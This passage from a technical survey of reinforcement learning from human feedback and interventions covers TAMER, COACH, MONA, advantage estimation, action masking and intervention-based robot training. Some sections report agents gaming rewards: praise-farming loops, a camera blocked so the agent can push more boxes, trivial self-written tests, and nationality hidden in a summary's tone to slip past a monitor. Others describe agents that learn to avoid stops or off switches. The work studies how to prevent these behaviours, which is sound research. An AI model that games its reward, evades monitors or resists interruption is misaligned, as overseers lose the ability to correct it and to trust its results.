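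The trainer has to do more work in return. Knox and Stone (2014) explain in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that with γ at 0, a trainer can teach the agent what to do in each state, but not what the goal is. If something blocks the usual path, an agent that has learned the goal can plan another route, but a TAMER agent needs more feedback.

### Loops that collect praise

Treating praise as ordinary reward with a long horizon might avoid this extra work, but Knox and Stone found that it often fails because people praise more than they criticise. In two earlier experiments with TAMER, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback, and the other gave equal amounts. Some of these trainers were training Tetris agents that could barely clear a line.

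If most steps earn praise, there is probably a loop that earns praise each time the agent repeats it. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent receives no more praise. If the loop earns an average reward of 0.5 per step, repeating it forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), or 50 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, the value is infinite and exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal.

Knox and Stone tested this on a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They used feedback models learned from 19 trainers as rewards, training a new agent on each. The agents ended with the worst possible score for all 19 models at γ = 1 and for 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Yet every model's agent collected more predicted praise at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five moved in loops.

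These trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate feedback, and they might have behaved differently with agents that also considered future feedback. In a second experiment, 42 people trained agents live on a small grid, with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Performance again got worse as γ rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but with so few people, the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been. Thirty-five of the 42 trainers created at least one loop with more praise than criticism.

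The same arithmetic would give a far-sighted agent a reason to avoid being stopped, because a stop that ends the episode takes away all future praise, even if the trainer never criticises the agent. With γ at 0, the agent would give no weight to praise lost after the current step.

An alternative to a short horizon is to let the task continue after the goal. Knox and Stone did this in their 2014 article by sending the agent back to the start and counting the praise it earned there. Agents then performed well at every γ below 1, and those with γ at 0.99 appeared to learn where the goal was and not just which steps to take. The remedy resembles bootstrapping at a time-out, because reward can continue after an attempt ends. The remedy was less reliable when the agent updated nearby states more often than distant ones, as most practical algorithms do.

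### Feedback relative to the current policy

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback however well the agent is doing overall. COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

Suppose the corridor agent takes the short route, whose correct value is 9, three times out of four, and otherwise takes the detour, worth 7.2. Its average is 8.55, so a trainer who judges each action against that average would give "short" +0.45 and "detour" −1.35. Once the agent always takes the short route, its average is 9 and "short" gets 0, so the trainer stops praising it.

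The two methods treat that silence differently. In Knox and Stone's grid experiment, the feedback model updated at every step and counted a step without feedback as 0, so its prediction for "short" would fall even though the trainer was satisfied. In COACH, feedback of 0 does not change the policy.

COACH also uses eligibility traces to apply feedback to earlier actions, so its horizon can be longer than TAMER's. If a trainer criticises the agent while stopping it for an unrelated reason, the traces assign part of the criticism to those earlier actions.

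### Local preferences in place of the return

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, ask the human for comparisons instead of scores. Their agent shows its trainer, the "parent", two clips that begin in the same state with different actions, and the parent picks one. Training then increases

π(a | s) / (π(a | s) + π(b | s))

where a is the first action of the preferred clip and b is the first action of the other. The agent never computes a return. In unfamiliar places it asks before acting, and the parent can reject both of its suggestions, which is a form of block.

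Frye and Feige tried this in the off-switch world of Leike and colleagues. They gave their agent 50 queries, each comparing single steps, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The agent's preferred route afterward never included the button that disables interruptions.

The parent in these experiments was a program. Frye and Feige also assume that a parent would never favour a clip of the agent avoiding an interruption. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn such a preference from a few queries, but not that human parents would have it.

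Single-step comparisons limit the agent to what its parent can recognise one move at a time. Frye and Feige therefore lengthen the clips during training. They show that with perfect feedback, lengthening the clips is equivalent to value iteration, a standard method for finding the policy with the highest return. In a gardening task, the parent's routine watered about two plants per episode, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent watered more than five. With clips of up to four steps, the parented agent came close to the best possible score.

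But longer clips also lengthen the horizon, and Frye and Feige ran the off-switch test only with single steps. With longer clips, the parent could see one agent press the button and reach the goal while another froze in the corridor. A parent who judged the clips by their results would prefer the one in which the agent pressed the button.

### Approval in place of later outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the one-step horizon and leave all the foresight to the overseer. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In each state, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

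rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. To train an agent this way, Farquhar and colleagues cut each episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on these. A stop at step 40 then has no direct effect on the target for step 39.

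MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in the main comparisons.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote one trivial test ten times. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests, because the reward for passing could not influence how it wrote its tests.

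In the second, a language model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average reward without using nationality is 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this by describing similar finances in a more negative tone when the applicant was English. Its performance dropped sharply when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the test applications. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect its performance.

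The monitor contributed little. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, most closely resembles a human stopping the agent. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both in. Pushing in both boxes earns at least 1.5 points in total, while pushing in one earns less than 1, so an agent that maximises reward learns to block the camera.

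Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. For MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

MONA's approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the task as intended, so the right answer was built into the approval. But Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed the behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on the agent failing to discover the trick.

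### What the short horizon costs

Without useful approval, a one-step agent can't learn a task whose reward comes later. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the approval from Camera Dropbox, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

Heath tried to replace the perfect approver with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended or exploitative behaviour, and Heath used the difference between their estimates as the approval. The best run never exploited the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to exploit anything. The run was also short, at 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once.

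Even a good approver limits what the agent can discover. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move because the approver wouldn't see its value. In 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose failures developers could usually detect and correct. They meant it for more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

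MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step. The programming agent in the MONA experiments could still have read the tests and hard-coded the answers. Disabling an off switch can also be a single action, so the agent will do it if the immediate reward and approval are high enough.

A designer can choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. Unlike a lower γ, such a horizon gives full weight to every reward within it and none to later rewards. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally improved performance but also made agents more likely to exploit the camera. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. A designer can't rely on this without knowing how many steps an exploit takes. In the corridor, even a two-step horizon is too long because it includes the stop.

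Scoring each step doesn't provide the same protection if training still adds up the scores. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent that edited videos while a judge scored every turn. When the weight on the judge's scores was fixed, the scores kept rising after the thirtieth update while task results got worse. The agent may have spent too many turns on behaviour the judge scored highly, much as Knox and Stone's agents went round in loops. Reducing the weight to zero between the twentieth and thirtieth updates largely solved the problem. On three of the four types of task, the agent then averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on results alone.

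### An approver who expects the stop

Under MONA, a stop can't change earlier decisions through the return, but it can still change them through the approver. In the corridor, both actions at S have an immediate reward of 0, so approval alone determines the agent's choice. If we ignore discounting, an approver who forecasts the task without interventions gives "short" an approval of 10 and "detour" an approval of 8. The agent therefore takes the short route, however often the overseer stops it.

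If the approver has watched the overseer stop half the trips and includes this in the forecast, the approver then gives "short" a 5 and "detour" still an 8, so the agent learns to take the detour. This is the same calculation that Sarsa makes from the log. The agent learns to take the detour even though its horizon is still one step and the approver may not want to help it escape oversight.

A theorem by Farquhar and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. MONA finds the best policy for a task if the approval equals the value of the next state under that policy. They present this as evidence that MONA can be fully competent. But if the task includes an overseer who stops half the trips, the best policy takes the detour, so approval that meets the theorem's condition will teach MONA to take the detour.

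One experiment by Farquhar and colleagues comes close to testing an approver who favours avoiding interventions. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the actual result of passing the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the model. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in its tone again, despite the one-step horizon. They also warn about using a prediction market as the approver. Traders might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high reward, which could lead the overseer to approve a trick without understanding it. Traders who bet on the corridor agent's reward would similarly take the stops into account and favour the detour.

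*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, in general, step-by-step scores must put the actions in the right order to preserve the best final result. If the accumulated scores rank a worse action above the best one, the agent will choose the worse action, and if the two tie, it may. In the corridor, approval can therefore be inaccurate as long as it is higher for "short" than for "detour". For example, an approver who expects stops on 15% of trips gives "short" 8.5, which doesn't change the agent's choice.

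For neutral stops, a designer could ask the approver to judge each action as if nobody would intervene, and could withhold the record of past stops. But if a stop is instructive, for example because the corridor is unsafe, the approver has to know about the stop and its reason and lower the approval for "short", because with a one-step horizon the stop in X can't otherwise affect the choice at S.

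## Estimating advantages when a human shares control

MONA gets its score for each action from an overseer. Policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, usually have to estimate a score from the rewards that follow. They change the policy's parameters in the direction

g = E[Σ Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Here ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the change that makes the chosen action more likely, and Âₜ is an estimate of the action's advantage:

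A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. The critic supplies V.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, build the estimate from the critic's temporal-difference errors:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

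The parameter λ sets how much the advantage estimate relies on observed rewards, from one step's reward at λ = 0 to the whole return at λ = 1. It plays the same role in the λ-returns used by value-learning methods.

### How far back a surprise reaches

The product γλ determines how much a later surprise affects the estimated advantage of an earlier action. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, a surprise ten steps later has a weight of 0.94¹⁰, or 0.54, and one fifty steps later has a weight of 0.05. Schulman and colleagues put the practical limit at around 1/(1 − γλ) steps, which is about 17 here.

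The simulated walking robots ran at 100 time steps per second, so 17 steps would last 0.17 seconds, and a stop half a second after a mistake would barely affect the mistake's estimated advantage.

Lowering λ to 0.5 would cut the weight at ten steps to less than 0.001. Even so, it often fails to keep neutral stops from affecting earlier choices, for the reason the corridor shows.

### Two channels in the corridor

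Suppose the agent chooses "short" and the overseer stops half its attempts in X. The estimate for "short" contains one error from S and one from X:

Â = [0.9V(X) − V(S)] + 0.9λ[r − V(X)]

The reward r is 10 if the agent gets through and 0 if the overseer stops it, so it averages 5. Before the baseline V(S) is subtracted, "short" therefore has an average score of

0.9 × [(1 − λ)V(X) + 5λ]

A stop can lower this score through either the critic's value for X or the later error, r − V(X). "Detour" still scores 7.2 at every λ.

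A critic trained on interrupted returns values X at 5. The later errors are then +5 and −5, which cancel out on average, so "short" scores 4.5 at every λ. If the critic still holds the uninterrupted value of 10, a completed trip causes no later error and a stopped trip causes an error of −10. "Short" then scores 9 − 4.5λ, the same as with λ-returns, so it again loses to "detour" once λ exceeds 0.4. Lowering λ reduces the effect that interruptions have through later errors, but not the effect they have through the critic's values.

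The baseline doesn't change which route the agent learns to prefer. Suppose the agent takes each route half the time, λ is 0.95, and the critic holds the uninterrupted values, so V(S) is 8.1. "Short" has an average advantage of −3.4 and "detour" has −0.9. Both are negative, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so "detour" becomes more likely because its advantage is less negative.

Ordinary training produces a critic whose values include the effect of the stops. Schulman and colleagues fit their critic to the observed returns, and half the returns from X are 0. If the stops begin after the critic has learned a value of 10 for X, a low λ protects the agent only briefly. With a learning rate of 0.1, that value falls below 8 after about five visits, and "short" then gets a lower advantage estimate than "detour" even with λ at 0.

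The critic also carries losses further back. If X came ten steps after the choice of route, the later error would have a weight of 0.54 at the settings above. A critic that predicted the stops would carry the loss back with a weight of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. This can help when a stop is instructive and the human reacts late, because the critic learns that the states just after the mistake tend to end badly, and the mistake itself then produces a negative error.

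Using a low λ would hurt performance anyway. Schulman and colleagues usually got their best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99, and one-step estimates performed poorly. They also prove that λ = 1 gives an unbiased estimate however wrong the critic is. But the estimate is unbiased for the return the agent actually receives, which includes the overseer's effect, so for a neutral stop it contains the whole leak. By the same standard, a critic that values X at 10 is inaccurate, and its bias protects the agent.

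The trainer can close both channels by leaving the human's steps out of the critic's data and ending the advantage sum at the control boundary, with V(X) replacing everything after it. The critic's targets for earlier states must also end there.

| Critic's value for X | Advantage sum | Score of "short" | With λ at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Continues through the stop | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | Continues through the stop | 9 − 4.5λ | 4.7 |
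| 5 | Ends before the stop | 4.5 + 2.25λ | 6.6 |
| 10 | Ends before the stop | 9 | 9 |

Only the last combination keeps "short" ahead of "detour" at ordinary settings of λ. It assumes that the chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action, which is the condition El Mhamdi and colleagues set for deleting steps. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) protects the critic in a related way, by keeping predicted takeovers out of the critic's target.

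### The step where the human acted

The trainer also has to decide what the policy should learn from the intervened step. One option is to credit the agent's proposed action with the outcome of the human's action. This fits the policy gradient's assumption that the policy chose the action being credited. But when the human makes a good rescue, the agent is rewarded for the mistake that prompted it, which is the same problem that logging proposed actions causes for value learners.

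Another option is to update the executed action, which the policy may rarely choose. Suppose the agent proposes "wait" on 5% of its visits to X and the overseer imposes it on half of the others. The agent then executes "wait" on 52.5% of visits, usually with a negative advantage. The update treats all of these as the policy's own choices, so it lowers the probability of "wait" about ten times as often as it should. The agent becomes less likely to choose the action the overseer uses to keep it safe.

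Corrections can mislead the agent in the same way. If the critic overestimates a dangerous state's value as 6 and the human's rescue earns a return of only 4, the advantage is −2, and the agent learns to avoid the rescue even if nothing better was possible.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared these options on a simulated quadrotor, using five algorithms with ten runs each. A safety program replaced unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones. Training on the replacements lowered performance, especially with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The study therefore recommends training on executed actions only when using an off-policy method. When the program instead substituted the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, training on the executed action helped. The policy could plausibly have chosen a nearby action itself,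 so small human corrections may be safer to learn from than large ones. But unlike a skilled person's corrections, random replacements give no guidance about which safe action is better, so the result may overstate the harm of training on human corrections.

The remaining option is to mask the intervened step, so the trainer leaves it out of the policy's update. The agent then learns nothing directly about "forward" or "wait" from that step. But the later error and the critic can still lower "short", because the mask applies only in X. Riedl and Harrison make a similar objection to switching off learning when someone presses a stop button. If that ends the trial, the agent still collects less reward and can discover that disabling the button leads to longer trials.

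### Masking actions before the choice

When a rule determines in advance which actions are forbidden, the trainer can mask those actions before the policy chooses. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, illustrate this with four equally likely actions. Ordinarily, choosing the first action and earning a reward of 1 changes the four actions' scores in the proportions

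0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25

If the third action is forbidden, the program sets its probability to nearly zero and gives the others a third each. The changes become

0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33

The forbidden action gets neither credit nor blame. Huang and Ontañón prove that this update is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy.

Despite the proof, masking can still influence earlier choices. If a program masks "forward" on half the visits to X, half the trips still end with a reward of 0, and "short" still scores 4.5. The valid gradient increases the reward the agent gets with the mask in place. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, this is reward maximisation, which favours avoiding states where oversight lowers the reward.

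Masking helps an agent learn its task. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game where most possible commands were invalid, such as orders to units that didn't exist. Agents with masks averaged a reward of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents that instead received penalties for invalid commands could match this on the smallest map, but none averaged more than 1 on the larger maps.

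The method worked less well when the program picked from the permitted actions but computed the update as though all actions were available, an error Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. The agents still earned high rewards, but their policies changed much more sharply between updates. On the largest map, they took 49% of the training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. The same mismatch can arise if a shield chooses a permitted action and the training code has no record of which actions the shield ruled out.

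When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average reward fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest. The agents had never learned to avoid invalid commands. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) report that the score fell from 45.6 to −0.9 in Craftax, a harder game. They largely solved this by also training the network to predict which actions were valid. With these predictions in place of the mask, the agent scored 43.2.

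When an agent trains without a mask, each time it tries an invalid action, the update makes that action less likely. Because the network shares parameters between states, the action also becomes less likely where it is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the action's probability can shrink exponentially before the agent reaches a state where it needs the action. In Craftax, the probability that an agent standing on a staircase would go down it fell from 0.023 to less than 0.0001 within 50 million frames.

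Human blocks could plausibly have the same effect as actions that are invalid under the rules of a game. If training penalizes "forward" whenever someone blocks it in corridor X, the agent may become less likely to go forward in other corridors where nobody objects. This would be a mistake even if the block was instructive, because the lesson concerned only X.

### Normalising advantages over a batch

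Many programs rescale advantages before using them. Huang and Ontañón subtract the batch's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Group-relative methods for language models also compare each result with its group's average. If the batch includes human stops, rescaling can change the updates for actions that no human interrupted.

For example, a batch of ten steps might contain four with an advantage of +1, four with −1, and two that end in neutral stops, with −10 each. The mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 4.1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation changes the three values to about +0.7, +0.2 and −2.0. The actions that started at −1 now have positive scores, even though they were worse than the policy's average action. The gap between them and the good actions is about a quarter of what it would be without the stops.

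Adding the same amount to every score normally doesn't change the average update. Schulman and colleagues prove this for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action, but their proof assumes that the policy chose the actions. Suppose the trainer rescales the batch and then masks the stopped steps, which removes half of the "forward" steps in X but none of the "wait" steps. A positive shift then reinforces "wait" more than it should, which is a leak in X itself. Removing the human's steps before computing the mean and standard deviation avoids this distortion, although dropping some actions more often than others can still cause problems if the critic's baseline is wrong.

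### Giving outcome labels only to the agent's last stretch

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a control boundary to real robots. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each attempt at a task produces only one label, success or failure, even when a person takes over partway through.

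Their rule depends on who was in control:

- If the robot worked alone, the whole attempt gets the label.
- If a person intervened, only the stretch that the policy controlled after the last intervention gets it.
- Earlier stretches under the policy's control stay in the data without an outcome label.
- The person's corrections serve as demonstrations, and successful ones also help the critic estimate how many steps remain.

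Without such a rule, a successful rescue would credit the robot's mistake, and a failure after a correction would blame the human's good actions.

The method, called HABC, has a critic that estimates the probability p that the task will succeed and the number of steps left. HABC compares each estimate before and after an action, relying more on the step count as p rises. It turns these comparisons into a weight between 0 and 2, before rescaling, that sets how strongly the policy should imitate the action. For example, an action that raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 while making ordinary progress gets a weight of about 1.7. Because each comparison covers only one step, a later error can't affect earlier actions through the advantage calculation, as it does with a high λ. It could still affect them through the outcomes the critic learns from, which the labelling rule controls.

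Fang and colleagues tested two-armed robots on closing a pencil pouch with a marker inside, opening a paper bag and putting a bottle in it, and filling a snack bag. Training began with 200 demonstrations per task. Each further round added 100 attempts, and a person took over about half of the failing ones and finished the task. They evaluated each saved version of the policy in 50 trials.

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, equal budget | Best HABC version after more training |
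|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Paper bag | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

In the equal-budget column, HABC had the highest success rate on every task among the methods that trained on new attempts. On the snack bag, however, it succeeded 11 times against 6 for demonstrations alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The final figures are better, but they come from the best version after extra rounds of data, and from a variant that also used the critic to weight the human's corrections.

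None of the experiments isolates the effect of the labelling rule. The closest comparison is between the Imit-Recap baseline and a version of HABC without the step-count output. The baseline doesn't use the rule, but it also has a different critic and discards actions below a threshold instead of weighting them. It kept only 19 to 27% of sampled actions, so it learned from much less of the robot's own experience. Comparing the two versions of HABC tests only the step-count output, which shortened successful attempts on all three tasks. A direct test would be to train the full method twice, changing only which steps receive the outcome label. Fang and colleagues also didn't measure whether their robots learned to seek or avoid help.

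### What the discarded stretch could teach

The stretch before a takeover often contains the mistake that made the takeover necessary, so leaving it unlabelled removes many failures from the critic's data. Suppose a robot would succeed on its own in 36 of 100 attempts, and a person rescues 32 of the other 64. If the trainer labels whole episodes by their final outcome, the success rate in the critic's data is 68%. If the trainer leaves the rescued attempts unlabelled, the rate is 36 out of 68, or 53%. Labelling the stretches before the rescues as failures would give the robot's actual unaided rate of 36%.

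This may matter less for HABC than it appears from the numbers, because the method compares probabilities as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If people rescue half the failures from every state, the log-odds rise by ln 2 everywhere, and the increase cancels when the method compares two states. The increase still affects how soon the method starts to favour speed over safety.

Selective rescues cause a more serious problem. Suppose two states each lead to success half the time without help. People rescue 90% of the attempts that would fail from the first state, because a jammed zip might damage the robot, but only 10% from the second. If rescued attempts are left unlabelled, the critic estimates the chance of success at 91% from the first state and 53% from the second. An action that leads from the second state to the first then looks like a large improvement, although it only brings the robot closer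 to a human who is likely to help. HABC reduces this effect by imitating the robot's own actions only from successful stretches. But although the rule is meant to prevent this kind of leak, it can still favour states where people tend to intervene.

Other methods keep some of this information. *ProgressFlip* (2026) divides a task into stages and splits the stage where the human took over into failure data before the takeover and recovery data after it. If a robot inserted a marker correctly and then jammed the zip, only the zip stage would supply failure data. *ValueFormer* (2026) lowers its value labels around a takeover, starting shortly before the human acts. It gives this period half weight because the human, not the policy, chooses the actions during a takeover.

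It is hard to determine from a takeover alone how far back to assign blame. *FailPoint-X* (2026) provides human takeovers and annotations of when each failure began and ended. Researchers could use such data to check whether a labelling rule assigns blame to the faulty actions or merely to the actions that preceded the takeover.

The end of a takeover can also be unclear. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that manual handovers depend on the operator's judgement and on when they press the button, so a correction can continue into states the policy already handles. Under HABC's rule, a late handover leaves less of the attempt for the outcome label. If the log marks the handover too early, the policy gets credit for the human's last actions. The corrections may also be poor demonstrations. *ROVE* (2026) assumes their quality varies, particularly when people control complex humanoid robots.

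Labelling the stretch before a takeover as a failure makes sense only if the human stepped in because the robot was failing, so this labelling also requires a record of why the human stepped in. Even then, a cautious operator may step in when the robot could have recovered. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording what triggered each takeover and what the correction was for, and keeping separate records of the stretches before, during and after the takeover.

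## Rewarding or penalising the intervention itself

In the settings covered so far, an intervention affects learning mainly through the task rewards it adds or removes. A designer can also reward or penalise the intervention itself. A penalty treats the intervention as evidence that the agent was doing something wrong, while a bonus treats the human's actions as worth repeating. Saunders and colleagues penalised blocked actions in their 2017 scheme, and robotics researchers have since built methods of both kinds. In each method, the designer has to choose which step in the log receives the penalty or bonus, and that choice largely determines what the agent learns.

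### Where the penalty lands in the corridor

Suppose going through X is unsafe, so the corridor's stops are now instructive, and each stop carries a penalty of c. The log stores executed actions, and the agent uses one-step Q-learning.

A penalty at the step where the overseer intervenes lowers the value of "wait", the action executed there, but teaches the agent nothing about the route. The value of "wait" falls to −c, while "forward" stays at 10. Q-learning passes back only the higher of the two values, so "short" stays at 9 however large c is.

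If the penalty goes on the step before, it applies to the action "short". Half the trips then start with a reward of −c, and every trip still bootstraps from a value of 10 in X. The average target for "short" is therefore 9 − c/2, which drops below the 7.2 for "detour" when c exceeds 3.6. An overseer who stops only one trip in ten would need a penalty above 18 for the same effect.

| Where the penalty goes | Learning rule | Value of "short" | Agent takes the detour |
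|---|---|---|---|
| Executed "wait" | Q-learning | 9 | Never |
| Executed "wait" | Sarsa | 4.5 − 0.45c | Always |
| Proposed "forward" | Q-learning | 4.5 − 0.45c, down to 0 | Always |
| "Short" | Q-learning | 9 − c/2 | If c is above 3.6 |

In the two middle rows, the stops would make the agent take the detour even without a penalty. The size of the penalty determines the route only in the last row. If the stops were neutral, that whole reduction of c/2 would be a leak.

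### Takeovers as the only reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops the task reward and penalises only the step before the human takes over. That step gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, including any steps the human then controls, which also go into the data.

The method is based on the idea that people can often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, while one that learned to avoid takeovers would stay out of the situation.

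In the corridor, RLIF values "short" at −0.5 and "detour" at 0. The agent takes the detour at any stopping rate above zero, since there is no task reward to set against the penalty. The overseer's timing therefore has to carry everything the agent needs to know about the task. Luo and colleagues state this as an assumption about the probability of a takeover in state s:

- β, if Q_ref(s, human's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ;
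- 1 − β, otherwise.

Q_ref is the human's judgement of how good each action is, δ is how much worse the agent's action may be before the human objects, and β is a number close to 1, such as 0.95. The human can be much better at judging actions than at driving.

Under this assumption, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most the shortfall of the better of two policies (the one the overseer judges by and the one the overseer drives by) plus δε/(1 − γ). Here δ is the overseer's tolerance, and ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with those two. With γ at 0.99, the last term is 100δε, so the guarantee weakens quickly if the overseer is lenient. The proof also assumes that the overseer applies the rule in every state.

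The simulated experiments compared overseers who followed the rule with overseers who stepped in at random. HG-DAgger, the main competing method, trains the policy to copy the human's corrections. The scores below are averages over three levels of human driving skill. The pen scores are success rates, while on the other two tasks a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | RLIF, rule-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
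|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| One-legged hopper | 109 | 91 | 49 |

RLIF's advantage was greatest when the human was bad at the task. With a human who scored about 20 on the walker task, RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger 12. Choosing well when to intervene mattered far more than controlling the walker well. When Luo and colleagues kept the human's skill the same but used a poor value function to decide when to intervene, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 34.

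The penalty doesn't explain all of RLIF's success. The hopper agent still scored 91 when takeovers were random and so unrelated to its mistakes. Its training began with 50 trajectories from an expert dataset, all labelled 0, which probably helped.

Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in about 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

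### Spreading the penalty over several steps

That robot took ten actions per second, so the penalty went to the action taken a tenth of a second before the operator touched the controls. The operator could hardly have reacted that quickly. If the operator took 0.15 to 0.4 seconds to react, as Knox and Stone assumed for TAMER, the mistake would have come two to four steps before the takeover.

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, spread the penalty over the last few steps under the robot's control. Counting back from the takeover, with i = 0 for the last of these steps, each reward becomes

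r − 0.05 × 0.6ⁱ, for i = 0, 1 and 2

The three penalties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, or about 0.1 per takeover. Only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalised, so the robot can lose at most about 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure. Iavorskaia and colleagues set this cap so that frequent takeovers wouldn't outweigh the task reward.

At seven actions per second, the three steps cover 0.43 seconds, which fits TAMER's window well, but the weights fit it less well. The heaviest penalty goes to the step that ended less than 0.15 seconds before the takeover, and Knox and Stone's assumption implies that the operator had no time to react to anything in that step. Iavorskaia and colleagues penalise earlier steps less because those steps are less certain to have contributed.

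Such small penalties would have little effect in the corridor. "Short" would fall from 9 to 8.975, and the agent would change route only if the penalty were more than seventy times as large. Small penalties can still matter where the task reward gives no guidance. Iavorskaia and colleagues ran their comparisons on one easy peg-insertion task, using Res-HIL, which trains a small correction on top of a fixed policy and has it copy the human's corrections. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it had reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Removing the imitation hurt more, with a success rate of only 20%.

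### Penalties from inconsistent people

When people time their interventions as inconsistently as the operators in *GAINS* did, the same action can lead to a penalty on one occasion and none on the next. An ordinary critic averages the two outcomes, whereas the critic used by Zhang and colleagues estimates the full distribution of returns. Their reward is 10 for success and −1 for the step before an intervention. When the robot explores, it samples several possible actions, averages the worst part of each one's estimated returns, and carries out the action with the highest average.

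This caution increases the effect of a penalty. Suppose the corridor agent judges each route by the worst 70% of its outcomes, a cut-off that Zhang and colleagues used. When stops on "short" are penalised, that 70% consists of all the stopped trips, which are half the total, and two-fifths of the rest. "Short" is then worth 9 − 5c/7, and the agent switches to the detour when c exceeds 2.5 instead of 3.6. The lower threshold helps if the stop is a lesson, but it makes a leak more likely if the stop was neutral and someone penalised it by mistake.

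In the simulated tests, people decided when to intervene and trained programs supplied the corrections. GAINS arranged boxes successfully in 94% of trials, well ahead of RLIF. On the same task, dropping the cautious choice of actions lowered the success rate by 13% and added 28 safety violations on average. Zhang and colleagues didn't test GAINS without the penalty, so how much the penalty contributed to the improvement is unknown. RLIF did badly on a real USB-insertion task, and they think this was probably because the operator couldn't see the plug well and stepped in late or at the wrong moments.

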